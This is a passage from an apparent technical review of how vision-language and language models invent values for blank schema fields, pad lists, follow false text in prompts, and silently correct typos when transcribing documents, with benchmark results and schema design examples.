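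These models may have produced the escape value so rarely because they overlooked it in a long prompt or weren't really following the schema. Usman therefore repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open models. They invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in every trial with one. In about 200 trials, no model used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two models used it a total of 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

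Usman interprets this as the models not using the escape value where it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that a post about a new diet, for example, suggests a likely sentiment more readily than a level of controversy, so the alternatives to "insufficient_evidence" are less likely in the controversy field. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Adding an escape value to the grammar made no difference to how often these models invented values overall.

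### Closed lists and free text

A second set of inputs shows which fields are most at risk. Usman wrote 20 customer support tickets that included details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, and a note saying that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or had escape values, but it invented something in every trial with required fields.

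| Required field | Type | GPT-5.5 invented a value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum count | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free string | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote in the free string field that no quote was available. A closed list doesn't allow such a remark, so the model chose "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. This may be a sensible guess, like reading an illegible payment term as 30 days, but people using the data can't tell that it is a guess.

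The three Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format. Sonnet had described the imaginary crowds in at least 90% of trials, so a model's rate of invention for one kind of field is evidently a poor guide to its rate for another. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned JSON with its own structure, which a program could read, giving a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included the transcript, all four closed models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals weren't due to a general tendency to avoid the schema.

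### An instruction against a required field

Usman also told models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, this instruction reduced inventions from 39% to 4%.

When fields were required, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models invented an answer in every trial, with or without the instruction. With the instruction, phi-4 returned null for everything, which cut its rate of invented answers from 100% to 0%. The schema had no escape values, so those nulls presumably broke it, and constrained decoding would have prevented them. Opus resisted inventing answers with or without the instruction.

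With only 10 trials per model, ten inventions are compatible with a true invention rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction may have helped a little without the test detecting it. But it clearly didn't come close to solving the problem for those four models. A company that writes a careful prompt and later switches to a strict schema could lose much of the prompt's protection.

PhantomFill has other limits as a guide to reading documents. Its inputs are synthetic English text, so it doesn't test whether a model can see that a field on a page is blank. A single independent author built and ran the study. The closed models ran through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions. People also normally infer sentiment, whereas they read an invoice number. Models may invent a missing number less often than a missing sentiment, or they may be no better at detecting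 that it is missing.

### Lists with a minimum length

PhantomFill's inputs contain no correct values for the requested fields. Real documents often contain some of the requested items, but fewer than the schema asks for. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, studied this in October with 558 documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. They first determined how many items of the requested kind each document contained, from none to six. They then asked eight open models for a list of k such items, where k was 1, 3 or 5.

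One email contained a single request, but the schema specified at least three requests. Qwen3.5-9B returned the actual request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

The table compares ways of stating the count. The middle column gives the share of outputs with more entries than the document has items, for documents with fewer items than requested, at k = 3 and 5. The last column covers the 105 documents with no such item, at k = 1.

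| How the request stated the count | List too long | At least one entry when there should be none |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 43.7% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum shown, with a line saying fewer is fine | about 31% | 31.8% |
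| Minimum enforced during decoding | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

Models made this error in about a third of cases even without any count, so a minimum isn't the only cause, but showing a minimum raised the rate by about 21 percentage points. The minimum added no entries when the document already had enough items, and a maximum barely changed the share of overlong lists. This suggests that models were filling the empty places and not just reacting to a number. The 90.1% rate under enforcement is weaker evidence about the models, because the decoder made a shorter list nearly impossible.

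When a minimum was shown, 62.9% of the extra entries were real text from the document but not the kind of item requested, and 29.5% were made up. Judging by Barali and Paudel's own labels, the second figure should probably be nearer 23%. A program that checks whether each entry appears in the document would pass about 47% of the extras. For example, it could pass a delivery charge that a model read correctly from an invoice but listed as a discount.

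Padding is an error only if the instruction takes priority over the schema. The instruction was to list all the items, but the schema set a minimum number of entries, and no truthful list could satisfy both. Barali and Paudel decided before the experiment to prioritize the instruction, since people usually write a schema before seeing the document. Anyone who disagrees can still use their measure of list length, which rose by an average of 0.62 entries when the schema showed a minimum.

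Telling models that fewer items are fine removed the padding on average, but the share of true items they missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum worked well on the empty documents, but half the lists for the other documents were still too long. The two smallest models hardly used the option.

Some software automatically rejects a list that is too short and sends the model the validation error. When Barali and Paudel returned such errors to Qwen3.5-9B, the share of those outputs with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. With reasoning on, the same model padded 81–83% of lists when it was shown a minimum length, up from 43–47% with reasoning off.

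These experiments also used text rather than page images and included no closed models. Closed models may pad less, as GPT-5.5's 3 inventions in 20 trials suggest. Minimums above 1 are rare in practice. Of 9,542 real schemas, 7.7% had a list with a minimum of at least 1, and only 0.3% had a minimum of 2 or more. The results for empty documents are therefore the most relevant to existing systems.

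### How the two ExtractBenches score blank fields

Two unrelated benchmarks named ExtractBench test extraction from actual documents. Both count a value in a blank field as an error, but they differ in how they treat a key that the model leaves out.

*ExtractBench*, which Contextual AI published in February, has 35 PDF documents. It distinguishes between a value, an explicit null and a missing key, so it can score invented values and omissions separately. Separate scores are useful because an invented tax amount puts false information into a company's accounts, while an omitted one leaves a gap that someone may notice.

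The July *ExtractBench*, from the company LlamaIndex, has 370 documents. It treats a missing key as null, so a model gets credit for a blank field whether it writes null or leaves the key out. *ExtractBench* describes inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms.

However, neither benchmark's main results include a separate rate for invented values. The July benchmark reports an F1 score over all fields, which also falls when a model misses a checkbox or puts a date in the wrong field. Its 14 systems score between 54.4% and 95.5% on dense documents, but these scores don't show how many errors were invented values. In the 169 documents whose fields people checked by hand, 84% of the fields have a marked location on the page, and most of the rest are blank. If about 16% of fields are blank, a model that read every printed value correctly and invented a value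 for every blank would still score around 84%.

The answer key for the benchmark's other real documents could also contain invented values. A value became a candidate answer when several extraction systems agreed on it. The systems were chosen from different families to avoid shared mistakes, but if they all filled a blank field with the same typical value, that value could end up in the key.

The February benchmark also compared putting the schema in the prompt with using the enforced modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% under enforcement, although enforcement is supposed to guarantee validity. Most of the fall came from a single résumé schema, which all three providers rejected as input. It had accounted for 26 of the 107 valid outputs when it was placed in the prompt. The rejections reflect limits on what the providers' software accepts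 and don't show whether enforcement led to more invented values.

Among these studies, only Corin's directly measures how often a model fails when the requested field was never on the page image. It found 13 failures in 24 runs on one receipt. Models make related errors on the redacted medical receipt from Ji and colleagues and the covered digits in He and colleagues' benchmark, but in both cases the missing information had once been on the page.

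### When naming fields helps

Prompts still need to name the fields to extract, and a good description can prevent a model from choosing the wrong value. When LlamaIndex's developers were writing their schemas, they found that extraction systems sometimes disagreed because a field had more than one defensible reading. They added alternative names, expected formats, hints about location and warnings about similar fields, and repeated this until the systems' answers converged. The systems could still agree on a wrong answer, but they can't answer reliably if the field is ambiguous.

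Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, measured how much a better prompt can help. They gave two models 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices, converted to text, and asked for dozens of fields. Every prompt described the fields in detail, for example by distinguishing the customer's name on the letter from the name in the contract. Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score was 78.39% with descriptions alone and 97.61% when the prompt also included three worked examples from other invoice layouts. Trying nineteen combinations of sampling settings changed its score by less than 0.6 points.

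Every prompt included the descriptions, so the gain came from the examples, and the study can't show what the descriptions contributed. The examples may also have helped with blank fields by showing how to handle them, but that is a guess.

Gómez and Sánchez report that the other model, Mistral-small, tended to output values for fields that weren't in the document. With one annotated example, it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 90.31%, so it found everything but also returned wrong values. It is unclear whether that tendency caused the wrong values. Gómez and Sánchez assessed each model only on fields that the invoice's template displays, so many of the wrong values must have been for fields that were present.

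Pressure to fill a list can also help a model find true items. In Barali and Paudel's experiments, enforcing a minimum number of entries raised recall from 0.83 to 0.91 over all documents. Extra entries may be acceptable in a first search through contracts if it misses fewer clauses and a lawyer will check the results anyway, but they probably aren't acceptable in data that goes straight into an accounting system.

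### Adding escape values to a schema

dottxt's *Receipt Data Extraction with VLMs*, a guide to extracting data under constrained decoding, makes most fields optional because not every receipt contains all of them. The same idea applies to invoices. This schema has no escape values:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "payment_term": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["Net 15", "Net 30", "Net 60", "Net 90"]
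    },
    "tax": { "type": "number" },
    "discounts": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "type": "string" },
      "minItems": 1
    }
  },
  "required": ["payment_term", "tax", "discounts"]
}
```

For an invoice with no payment term, tax line or discount, every valid output gives a false payment term and a false tax amount, such as "Net 30" and 0. The list of discounts needs an entry as well. A model could truthfully write "none" there, but nothing in the schema suggests it, and the model might copy some other line instead. A revised version could look like this:

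```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "payment_term_status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["printed", "unreadable", "not_on_document"]
    },
    "payment_term": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "Copy as printed. Null unless status is printed."
    },
    "tax": {
      "type": ["number", "null"],
      "description": "Printed amount only. Do not calculate it."
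    },
    "discounts": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "type": "string" },
      "description": "Empty list if the invoice shows none."
    }
  },
  "required": ["payment_term_status", "payment_term", "tax", "discounts"]
}
```

The model can now return a truthful output for the same invoice, with a status of "not_on_document", null for the payment term and the tax, and an empty list of discounts. The payment term can be any string, so the model can also return "Net 80 days". All the keys are still required, so a missing key indicates a fault rather than a blank field.

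The status field distinguishes a payment term that a stain has made unreadable from one that the invoice never included. It comes first because the model writes fields in order and would otherwise write a value before indicating whether the invoice has one. Whether this order helps is untested, but a program can at least flag any output that gives both "not_on_document" and a payment term.

The revised schema allows a model to give the truthful answer but doesn't ensure that it will. Most of the open models in PhantomFill would probably still return a payment term, so a company should test the schema on invoices known to have no payment term. Even if a model invents no terms in 50 such invoices, its true rate of inventing them could still be as high as about 6%.

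## Facts and hints placed in the prompt

A schema can push a model to give some value, and a prompt can go further by supplying the value itself. Such a value can enter the prompt in at least five ways. For the invented invoice that prints "Net 80 days", each could suggest a value of 30.

| Content in the prompt | Example | What it tells the model about this invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A premise in the question | "On what date does the 30-day payment term end?" | The user's belief, which may be wrong |
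| A description | "This supplier normally gives 30 days to pay" | What is likely, at most |
| Draft OCR text | "Payment terms: Net 30 days", from an engine that misread the 8 | A second reading of the same print |
| An earlier page's transcript | Another invoice from the supplier, with "Net 30 days" | What is likely, at most |
| A worked example | A sample output that contains "Net 30" | Nothing |

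Draft OCR text in the prompt can help a model read faint print, so a model that ignored all prompt content would lose useful information. But the sample output should only show the model what format to use, so its "Net 30" should not influence the reading.

### False descriptions of documents

*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a description contradicts the image. Its document test used 1,000 questions from DocVQA, a standard set of questions about scanned documents. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a true description that contained the answer and a similar false one that led to a different answer. For the results below, the team gave ten VLMs the image, the question, one of the descriptions and a warning that the text might contain errors.

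| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with false description | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.2% | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.8% | 40.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 52.1% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.0% | 38.4% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6% | 10.0% | 87.8% |

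The text preference ratio (TPR) measures which source a model follows when the two disagree. Deng and colleagues first asked each question with only the image and then with only the text. They kept the cases where the model gave two different answers, and checked which one it repeated when it had both sources:

TPR = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

Here p_txt is the share of these cases in which the model repeated its text-only answer, and p_img is the share in which it repeated its image-only answer. If a model repeated the text answer in 30 of 100 cases, repeated the image answer in 50 and gave a different answer in 20, its TPR would be 30/80, or 37.5%. The ratio excludes those 20 answers, even though many may be errors that the conflict caused. It also doesn't depend on which answer was right, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm from the conflict.

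Models that read documents poorly tended to follow the text more, possibly because they had little visual evidence to check it against. The exception was Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the highest accuracy of the ten models with the image alone but still lost 33 points when a false description was added, compared with 2.4 for Claude Sonnet.

A model's result with one kind of misleading text is a poor guide to how it will handle another. In another test, the models had to name the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's HTML. Inserting a false brand name into the HTML lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy only from 89.68% to 86.48%, but lowered Molmo-7B-D's from 87.44% to 41.44%.

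These are all early models, and training can apparently change the behaviour. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 examples, some with true, false or irrelevant text added. The examples came from text-only data and questions about photographs, but the training also helped with documents. The model's accuracy on DocVQA, averaged over the three kinds of added text, rose from 80.83% to 88.97%, and its accuracy with no added text barely changed.

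### Strong evidence and heavy weighting

A model might follow a false description because it gives text too much weight. It might also weigh text and image fairly but get clearer evidence from the text, since a sentence that states an answer is easier to use than a number in a crowded table. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, October 2026) separated these explanations.

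They reused the false passages that Deng and colleagues had written for DocVQA and for photographs, and added a third set of images. For each of 2,765 questions, they measured how strongly a model preferred the text's answer to the image's answer, in log-odds. They did this with the question alone, with the text added, with the image added, and with both. The preference with the question alone is the prior, π₀. Subtracting it from the preference with text gives e_T, the evidence from the text, and doing the same for the image gives e_V. Their rule for the preference with both sources is:

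s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

If both weights β equal 1, this is the log-odds formula for weighing print against context, with a separate term for the prompt. If β_T is larger than β_V, the model gives text more weight than a fair combination would.

Barua and colleagues then blurred the images in steps and replaced growing shares of the words in the passages. They fitted the rule's weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict preferences on new questions where both were damaged. The rule accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the four small open models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse.

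This result is a little surprising, since self-attention mixes the page and the prompt inside the model. Allowing for an interaction between the two sources barely improved the predictions. The weights also still applied when the team instead blacked out parts of the image and made the passages less relevant.

The table shows their results for undamaged DocVQA inputs. The last column is the product of the other two, and values above 1 mean that the text contributes more than the image before counting the prior.

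| Model | Text evidence relative to image evidence | Weight on text relative to image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.86 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

On documents, two of the four models gave text considerably less weight than the image, and the other two did not give it much more. For all four, however, the passages supplied stronger evidence than the page images. The "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues describe may therefore come mostly from the strength of the text in these tests. The errors can still cause harm, since a user's mistaken remark can be as explicit as the text in these tests.

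Blur had an especially large effect on documents. Qwen3.5-4B relied more on the image than on the false text when pages were sharp, but a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels was enough to reverse this. The change was more gradual on photographs, probably because mild blur destroys small print but leaves large objects recognisable.

In the invented invoice, the combined odds with clear digits were 20 to 1 for the correct reading, 80. A remark in the prompt that adds odds of 20 to 1 for 30 would cancel this out, making the model equally likely to write either number. If the model gives the remark only 0.65 of its full weight, the odds would be about 3 to 1 for 80. With slightly blurred digits and a fully weighted remark, the odds would be 50 to 1 for 30.

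The study is a limited guide to transcription because it scored two candidate answers to a question and did not ask models to copy a line of print. The team found that the rule also fitted larger models from the same families, but did not test any closed models.

### Newer models and unusual photographs

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, September 2026) tested more capable models. It uses the term "contextual sycophancy" for cases where supplied text overrides what an image shows. Half of its 998 cases use photographs and half use images of scenes that contradict common sense. For each strange scene, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question that people could answer from common sense and a false sentence supporting that answer.

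| Model | Strange scenes, image only | Strange scenes with false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.1 did far worse with the false sentence. On the ordinary photographs, its accuracy fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with the sentence. The other five models did better with the false sentence, perhaps partly because the prompt containing it also told models to give priority to the image, while the image-only prompt did not. A false sentence may also draw attention to the relevant part of the picture. The comparison can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that false text is harmless for the five models.

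GPT-5.1's score of 7.9% also depends heavily on which model wrote the false text. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the strange scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Vaguer versions of Gemini's sentences raised GPT-5.1's score above its score with no text. Lai and Huang simultaneously changed how specific, tentative and image-like the wording was, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

These results don't support the simple claim that newer models have learned to ignore false text. They also don't show how the same models would treat a false statement about a document. A strange scene conflicts with common sense as well as with the false text, whereas the payment term "Net 80 days" is less strange.

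### Asking about something that isn't there

A question can contain a false statement by accident. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues studied this in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), using pictures of countable objects. They used Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, which each have about 7 billion parameters.

Researchers first asked a model how many objects an image contained, and kept only the images whose objects it counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe more objects than the image showed. For a picture of three waterlilies, for example, the request might be "Describe the four waterlilies in the image". If the model described four without correcting the number, the researchers recorded a prompt-induced hallucination. A failure to count can't easily explain this, because the model had just counted the same objects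 correctly.

When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They followed the prompt's wrong count in roughly 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they followed it much more often, in up to 80–90% of cases, and the size of the error hardly mattered. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models also became less confident over the same range. When asked a neutral question about a picture with few objects, they gave the true count a high probability. From about five objects, they gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, though the true count was still the top answer. Across individual images, the correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. Low confidence therefore explains part of the pattern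 in the first two models and very little in the third. The result for the first two fits the additive rule, in which weaker visual evidence gives a false premise more influence.

### Disabling attention heads

Rudman and colleagues disabled parts of the models to find out how the number gets from the prompt into the answer. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For each token, a head calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are and passes on a mixture of information from the most relevant ones. A head could carry information from the "four" in the prompt to the position where the model is about to write a number.

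The team disabled heads with a method called mean ablation. If H_t is a head's output at token t and the input has T tokens, the mean is

μ = (1/T) Σ H_t

and the method replaces the head's output at every token with μ. The head still sends a signal of typical size to the next step, but the signal no longer depends on which token it came from. If the model then stops repeating the prompted number, the head must have helped to produce that behaviour. This is stronger evidence than observing where a head's attention goes, because the researchers change the head and see what happens to the answer.

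They disabled one head at a time and ranked the heads by how often the answer changed from the prompted number to the true one. In Qwen2-VL, disabling the top head alone corrected 38.9% of the hallucinations. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

| Result with a false number in the prompt | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | Janus-Pro |
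|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the prompt, intact model | 56.51% | 42.58% | 64.10% |
| Followed the prompt, random heads disabled | 54.60% | 37.80% | 58.30% |
| Followed the prompt, chosen heads disabled | 3.22% | 1.42% | 10.19% |
| Gave the true count, intact model | 37.70% | 45.68% | 30.54% |
| Gave the true count, chosen heads disabled | 70.66% | 77.80% | 70.90% |

The models could still count when the prompt was neutral, and their scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. However, disabling ten heads in Qwen2-VL instead of three corrected only 3.43% of the hallucinations, apparently because it interfered with the model's ability to write an answer.

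Many of the chosen heads are in the first layers of the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, and they share their two most influential heads and half of their top ten. This suggests that the tendency comes largely from the language model and remains after visual training.

The researchers had chosen the three heads using the counting task, but disabling them also changed answers about colour. When asked to describe a purple banana in a picture of a yellow one, Qwen2-VL accepted the false colour in 79.73% of cases before the heads were disabled and in 20.28% afterwards. The effect was weaker in Janus-Pro, which still accepted the false colour in 44.58% of cases.

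It is unknown whether any of this applies to reading text. Recognising a clear "80" may be more like counting three objects than counting nine. If so, a model would usually resist a false premise and give in mainly to small errors, such as one wrong digit. To find out, researchers could ask a model to "copy the line with the 30-day payment term" from an invoice where the printed term is 80 days, and compare its answers with those to a neutral request. They would need to vary the sharpness of the print and the size of the error, then disable the same heads and check that the model could still use correct text in the prompt, since users sometimes want the model to copy from it.

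### Draft OCR text as a hint

Draft OCR text is the clearest case where copying from the prompt can help. Greif, Griesshaber and Greif (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition*, tested this on 30 pages from 18th- and 19th-century German city directories. They gave a VLM the page image and a draft made by Print M1, a model on the transcription platform Transkribus, and asked it to correct the text. The table gives character error rates under a lenient count, which ignores capitals, punctuation and non-ASCII characters such as ä and ö, and a stricter count, which includes them.

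| Input | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Print M1's draft, uncorrected | 3.67% | 4.95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image only | 1.27% | 2.08% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image and draft | 0.84% | 1.91% |
| GPT-4o, image only | 6.31% | 7.19% |
| GPT-4o, image and draft | 1.00% | 2.17% |

Both models made fewer errors with the image and the draft than with the image alone, and fewer than the draft itself contained. Under the lenient count, adding the draft cut GPT-4o's error rate by about five-sixths and Gemini's by about a third. Under the strict count, it cut Gemini's by only 8%, which matters to anyone who needs the spelling and punctuation exactly as printed.

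The models clearly did not copy the drafts wholesale. Several scans showed part of a neighbouring page, which Print M1 had also transcribed. For the Lübeck directory of 1870, its draft had an error rate of 9.81%, which Gemini reduced to 0.45%. Across all 30 pages, Gemini's corrected text had 23% as many errors as the draft, so at most about 23% of the draft's errors could have survived. Greif and colleagues don't report how many did.

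Gemini's corrections raised the error rate of the draft for the 1810 Riga directory from 1.68% to 1.98%, so Gemini must have introduced some errors of its own. It did no better with the draft than without it (1.96%). Correction can therefore make good drafts of some pages worse even when it lowers the error rate on average.

In a preliminary test, Greif and colleagues also gave a model its own earlier transcript as the draft and saw no notable improvement. Two readings are most useful when their errors are independent. Print M1 and Gemini probably misread different letters, so one can help correct the other. A model that reads a page twice is likely to make many of the same mistakes both times, and its own draft may make those mistakes look more certain.

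Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, found a similar benefit for modern English handwriting. They built 107 short documents from IAM, a standard collection of handwritten pages, and produced the drafts with Microsoft's Azure OCR. GPT-4o's error rate was 0.92% with the images alone, 1.21% with the drafts alone, and 0.72% with both. Gemma-3-27B's rates were 2.31%, 2.93% and 1.78%. The drafts helped only alongside the images, since without the image a model has to guess which odd strings are OCR errors and which the writer produced.

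Supplied text also helps with editing text inside images, where changing one piece of text can mean that others have to change. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that adding an OCR transcript to the prompt raised the share of these constraints that models found by about 27 percentage points on 50 cases.

None of these studies planted errors in a draft, which would measure harmful copying directly. Researchers could change a few clearly printed words in an otherwise correct draft and count how many changes remain in the model's output. Changing "80" to "30" in some drafts and to "70" in others would show whether a plausible error remains more often than an unlikely one.

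### Text from earlier pages

A program that transcribes a long document page by page can include the previous page's transcript in each prompt. This helps the model complete a word that runs over the page break or recognise a name that has already appeared. But the model may also make the transcripts more consistent than the pages are. If a register spells a surname "Meyer" on one page and "Meier" on the next, a transcript with "Meyer" on both will still look plausible.

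Gutteridge and colleagues come closest to testing this, although they supplied OCR drafts of all pages at once rather than a finished transcript of the previous page. In one of their methods, the model received all the drafts but an image of only the first page. GPT-4o's error rate was 0.85%, slightly lower than when it received images of all pages and no drafts. Gemma-3-27B's error rate was 1.36%, its lowest with any method.

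The method works because OCR engines tend to repeat their mistakes when the handwriting stays the same. In one example, the draft had a "1" where the writer had put an "i". The model could see this on the first page and used the pattern to restore the word "in" on the second page, which it had not seen. The correction was right, but the model had inferred it, so it could not have distinguished a slip by the writer on the second page from an OCR error.

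The models were no less accurate on IAM when they received all the page images at once instead of one by one. GPT-4o's error rate was 0.92% either way, and Gemma's fell from 2.31% to 1.97%. But an overall error rate doesn't show whether a model put a name or number from one page into its transcription of another. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens.

### Sample values in worked examples

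Many extraction prompts include a worked example with made-up values. Greif and colleagues included four sample entries in their prompt for extracting names, occupations and addresses from the city directories. One was for a schoolmaster named Wilhelm Friedrich Becker who lived at "Alexanderplatz C201". They also told the models to return null for missing fields and not to guess. They don't report whether any sample values turned up in the results.

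Studies of worked examples mostly report overall accuracy, and their results conflict. Three examples raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 19 points on the Spanish electricity invoices used by Gómez and Sánchez. *Problem Solved?* (2025), which tested three early language models on documents with complex layouts, reports that examples lowered the average F1 score, from 0.650 with none to 0.589 with one and 0.580 with five. A model that copied sample values into its output would score lower, but so would one confused by a longer prompt, and overall scores don't show which happened.

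The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *From Pixels to Pairs* (September 2026), a benchmark for extracting labelled values from noisy documents, kept the number of examples at three but varied which ones the models saw. This changed the scores of both models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA 3-8B. *LLM-Based Information Extraction to Support Scientific Literature Research and Publication Workflows* (2025) suggests that examples can also bias a model towards particular categories, but does not test this directly.

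Again, there seems to be no published measurement of how often models copy sample values into their output. Such a measurement needs a comparison, because a model may write "Net 30" for an invoice with no payment term whether or not the prompt contains it. The copying rate for a sample value x is

P(output is x | x in the example) − P(output is x | another value in the example)

with the same documents and the same prompt otherwise. A common value and a rare one would answer different questions. With "Net 30", the experiment would show whether an example strengthens an expectation that the model already has. With a term such as "Net 83", almost any appearance in the output would have to come from the prompt. The documents should include some with a different printed term, some with an illegible one and some with none, since the additive rule predicts more copying where the page offers less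 evidence. If "Net 83" never appeared in 300 outputs of one kind, the copying rate for such documents would probably be below 1%.

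## Instructions and procedures meant to secure a literal reading

The easiest remedy to try is adding a sentence to the prompt that asks the model to keep errors. The main tests in SceneFaith and FaithC4 used prompts that did not warn about misspellings, so the rewriting they found is what models do by default.

### Telling a model not to correct

Lee and colleagues repeated part of FaithC4 with a longer prompt. They warned the models that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and asked for everything exactly as it appears, with no corrections. They tested this prompt on two models, using only English pages. In the table, each word error rate for altered pages is the rate for original pages plus the published increase.

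| Model and prompt | Original | Scrambled | Lookalike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.29% | 2.33% | 2.34% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no correction | 0.66% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no correction, reasoning on | 0.29% | 1.50% | 1.81% | 1.55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.25% | 1.73% | 1.88% | 0.99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no correction | 0.34% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 0.84% |
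| Qwen3.5-4B, no correction, reasoning on | 0.44% | 1.51% | 1.42% | 0.85% |

Lee and colleagues report that the instruction reduced the damage from altered words by roughly 30–50%. But they measure damage as the difference in errors between altered and original pages, and the instruction also increased errors on the original pages, which shrinks that difference. Total errors on the altered pages fell by 10–26%.

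For Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction removed 0.60 errors per 100 words on scrambled pages and added 0.37 on clean ones. It would reduce total errors only if at least 38% of a collection's pages were like the scrambled ones. An archive might still prefer to use it, since a silent correction can do more harm than an obvious slip. The published rates don't separate these two kinds of error, so it isn't certain that the model made fewer silent corrections.

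With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages went back to 0.29%, although the model wrote no reasoning. Something else must have differed between the runs, and it could also explain the rise to 0.66%. Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty reasoning blocks, so the test can't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that transcription doesn't benefit from deliberate reasoning.

### DAISY's 317-page report

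A similar instruction seemed to work better in *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, a test by the DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible publishing. Gemini 3.5 Flash converted the 317-page final report of a Canadian public inquiry into structured text. Each comparison covers about 70,000 words, so the two million in the title may be the total across all tools and repeated runs.

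The first prompt contained detailed rules for headings, tables and footnotes but no instruction to transcribe the text verbatim. Gemini made four changes. It corrected "theme" to "them" and "would came" to "would come", altered the spelling of a Mi'kmaq place name, and turned the surname Mae into Mac.

The new prompt required a character-for-character transcript, even where the text was clearly wrong, and put fidelity ahead of readability. It also listed the permitted changes, such as removing page numbers and rejoining words split at the end of a line. Without that list, a model that followed the instruction strictly might keep the hyphen in "estab-lished".

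Over five runs with this prompt, Gemini made five changes in total, with at most two in any run. Comparing that total with the 350,000 words involved would understate how often Gemini corrects typos, because most of those words had nothing to correct. The report contains at least four typos that one or more of the tools corrected. Gemini corrected two of the four with the first prompt. With the new one, it had 20 chances to correct them (four typos in each of five runs) and did so three times, or 15%. The numbers are small and the first prompt apparently ran only once, so the true improvement could be much larger or smaller.

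Some tools did worse. Marker, a conversion program built on neural networks, made the same seven changes in all seven runs, including "denturist" to "dentist". Mistral OCR repeatedly turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese". ABBYY FineReader, a traditional engine, kept the typos. It made seven errors, all with accented or non-English characters. After the testers added French to its language settings, it made only one.

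The test also shows that a bad reference text can make a model look less accurate than it is. In the first comparison, Gemini appeared to get 3.34% of words wrong. When the testers checked the printed pages, they found that most of the errors were in the reference, the text stored inside the PDF, which contained strings such as "COvID-19".

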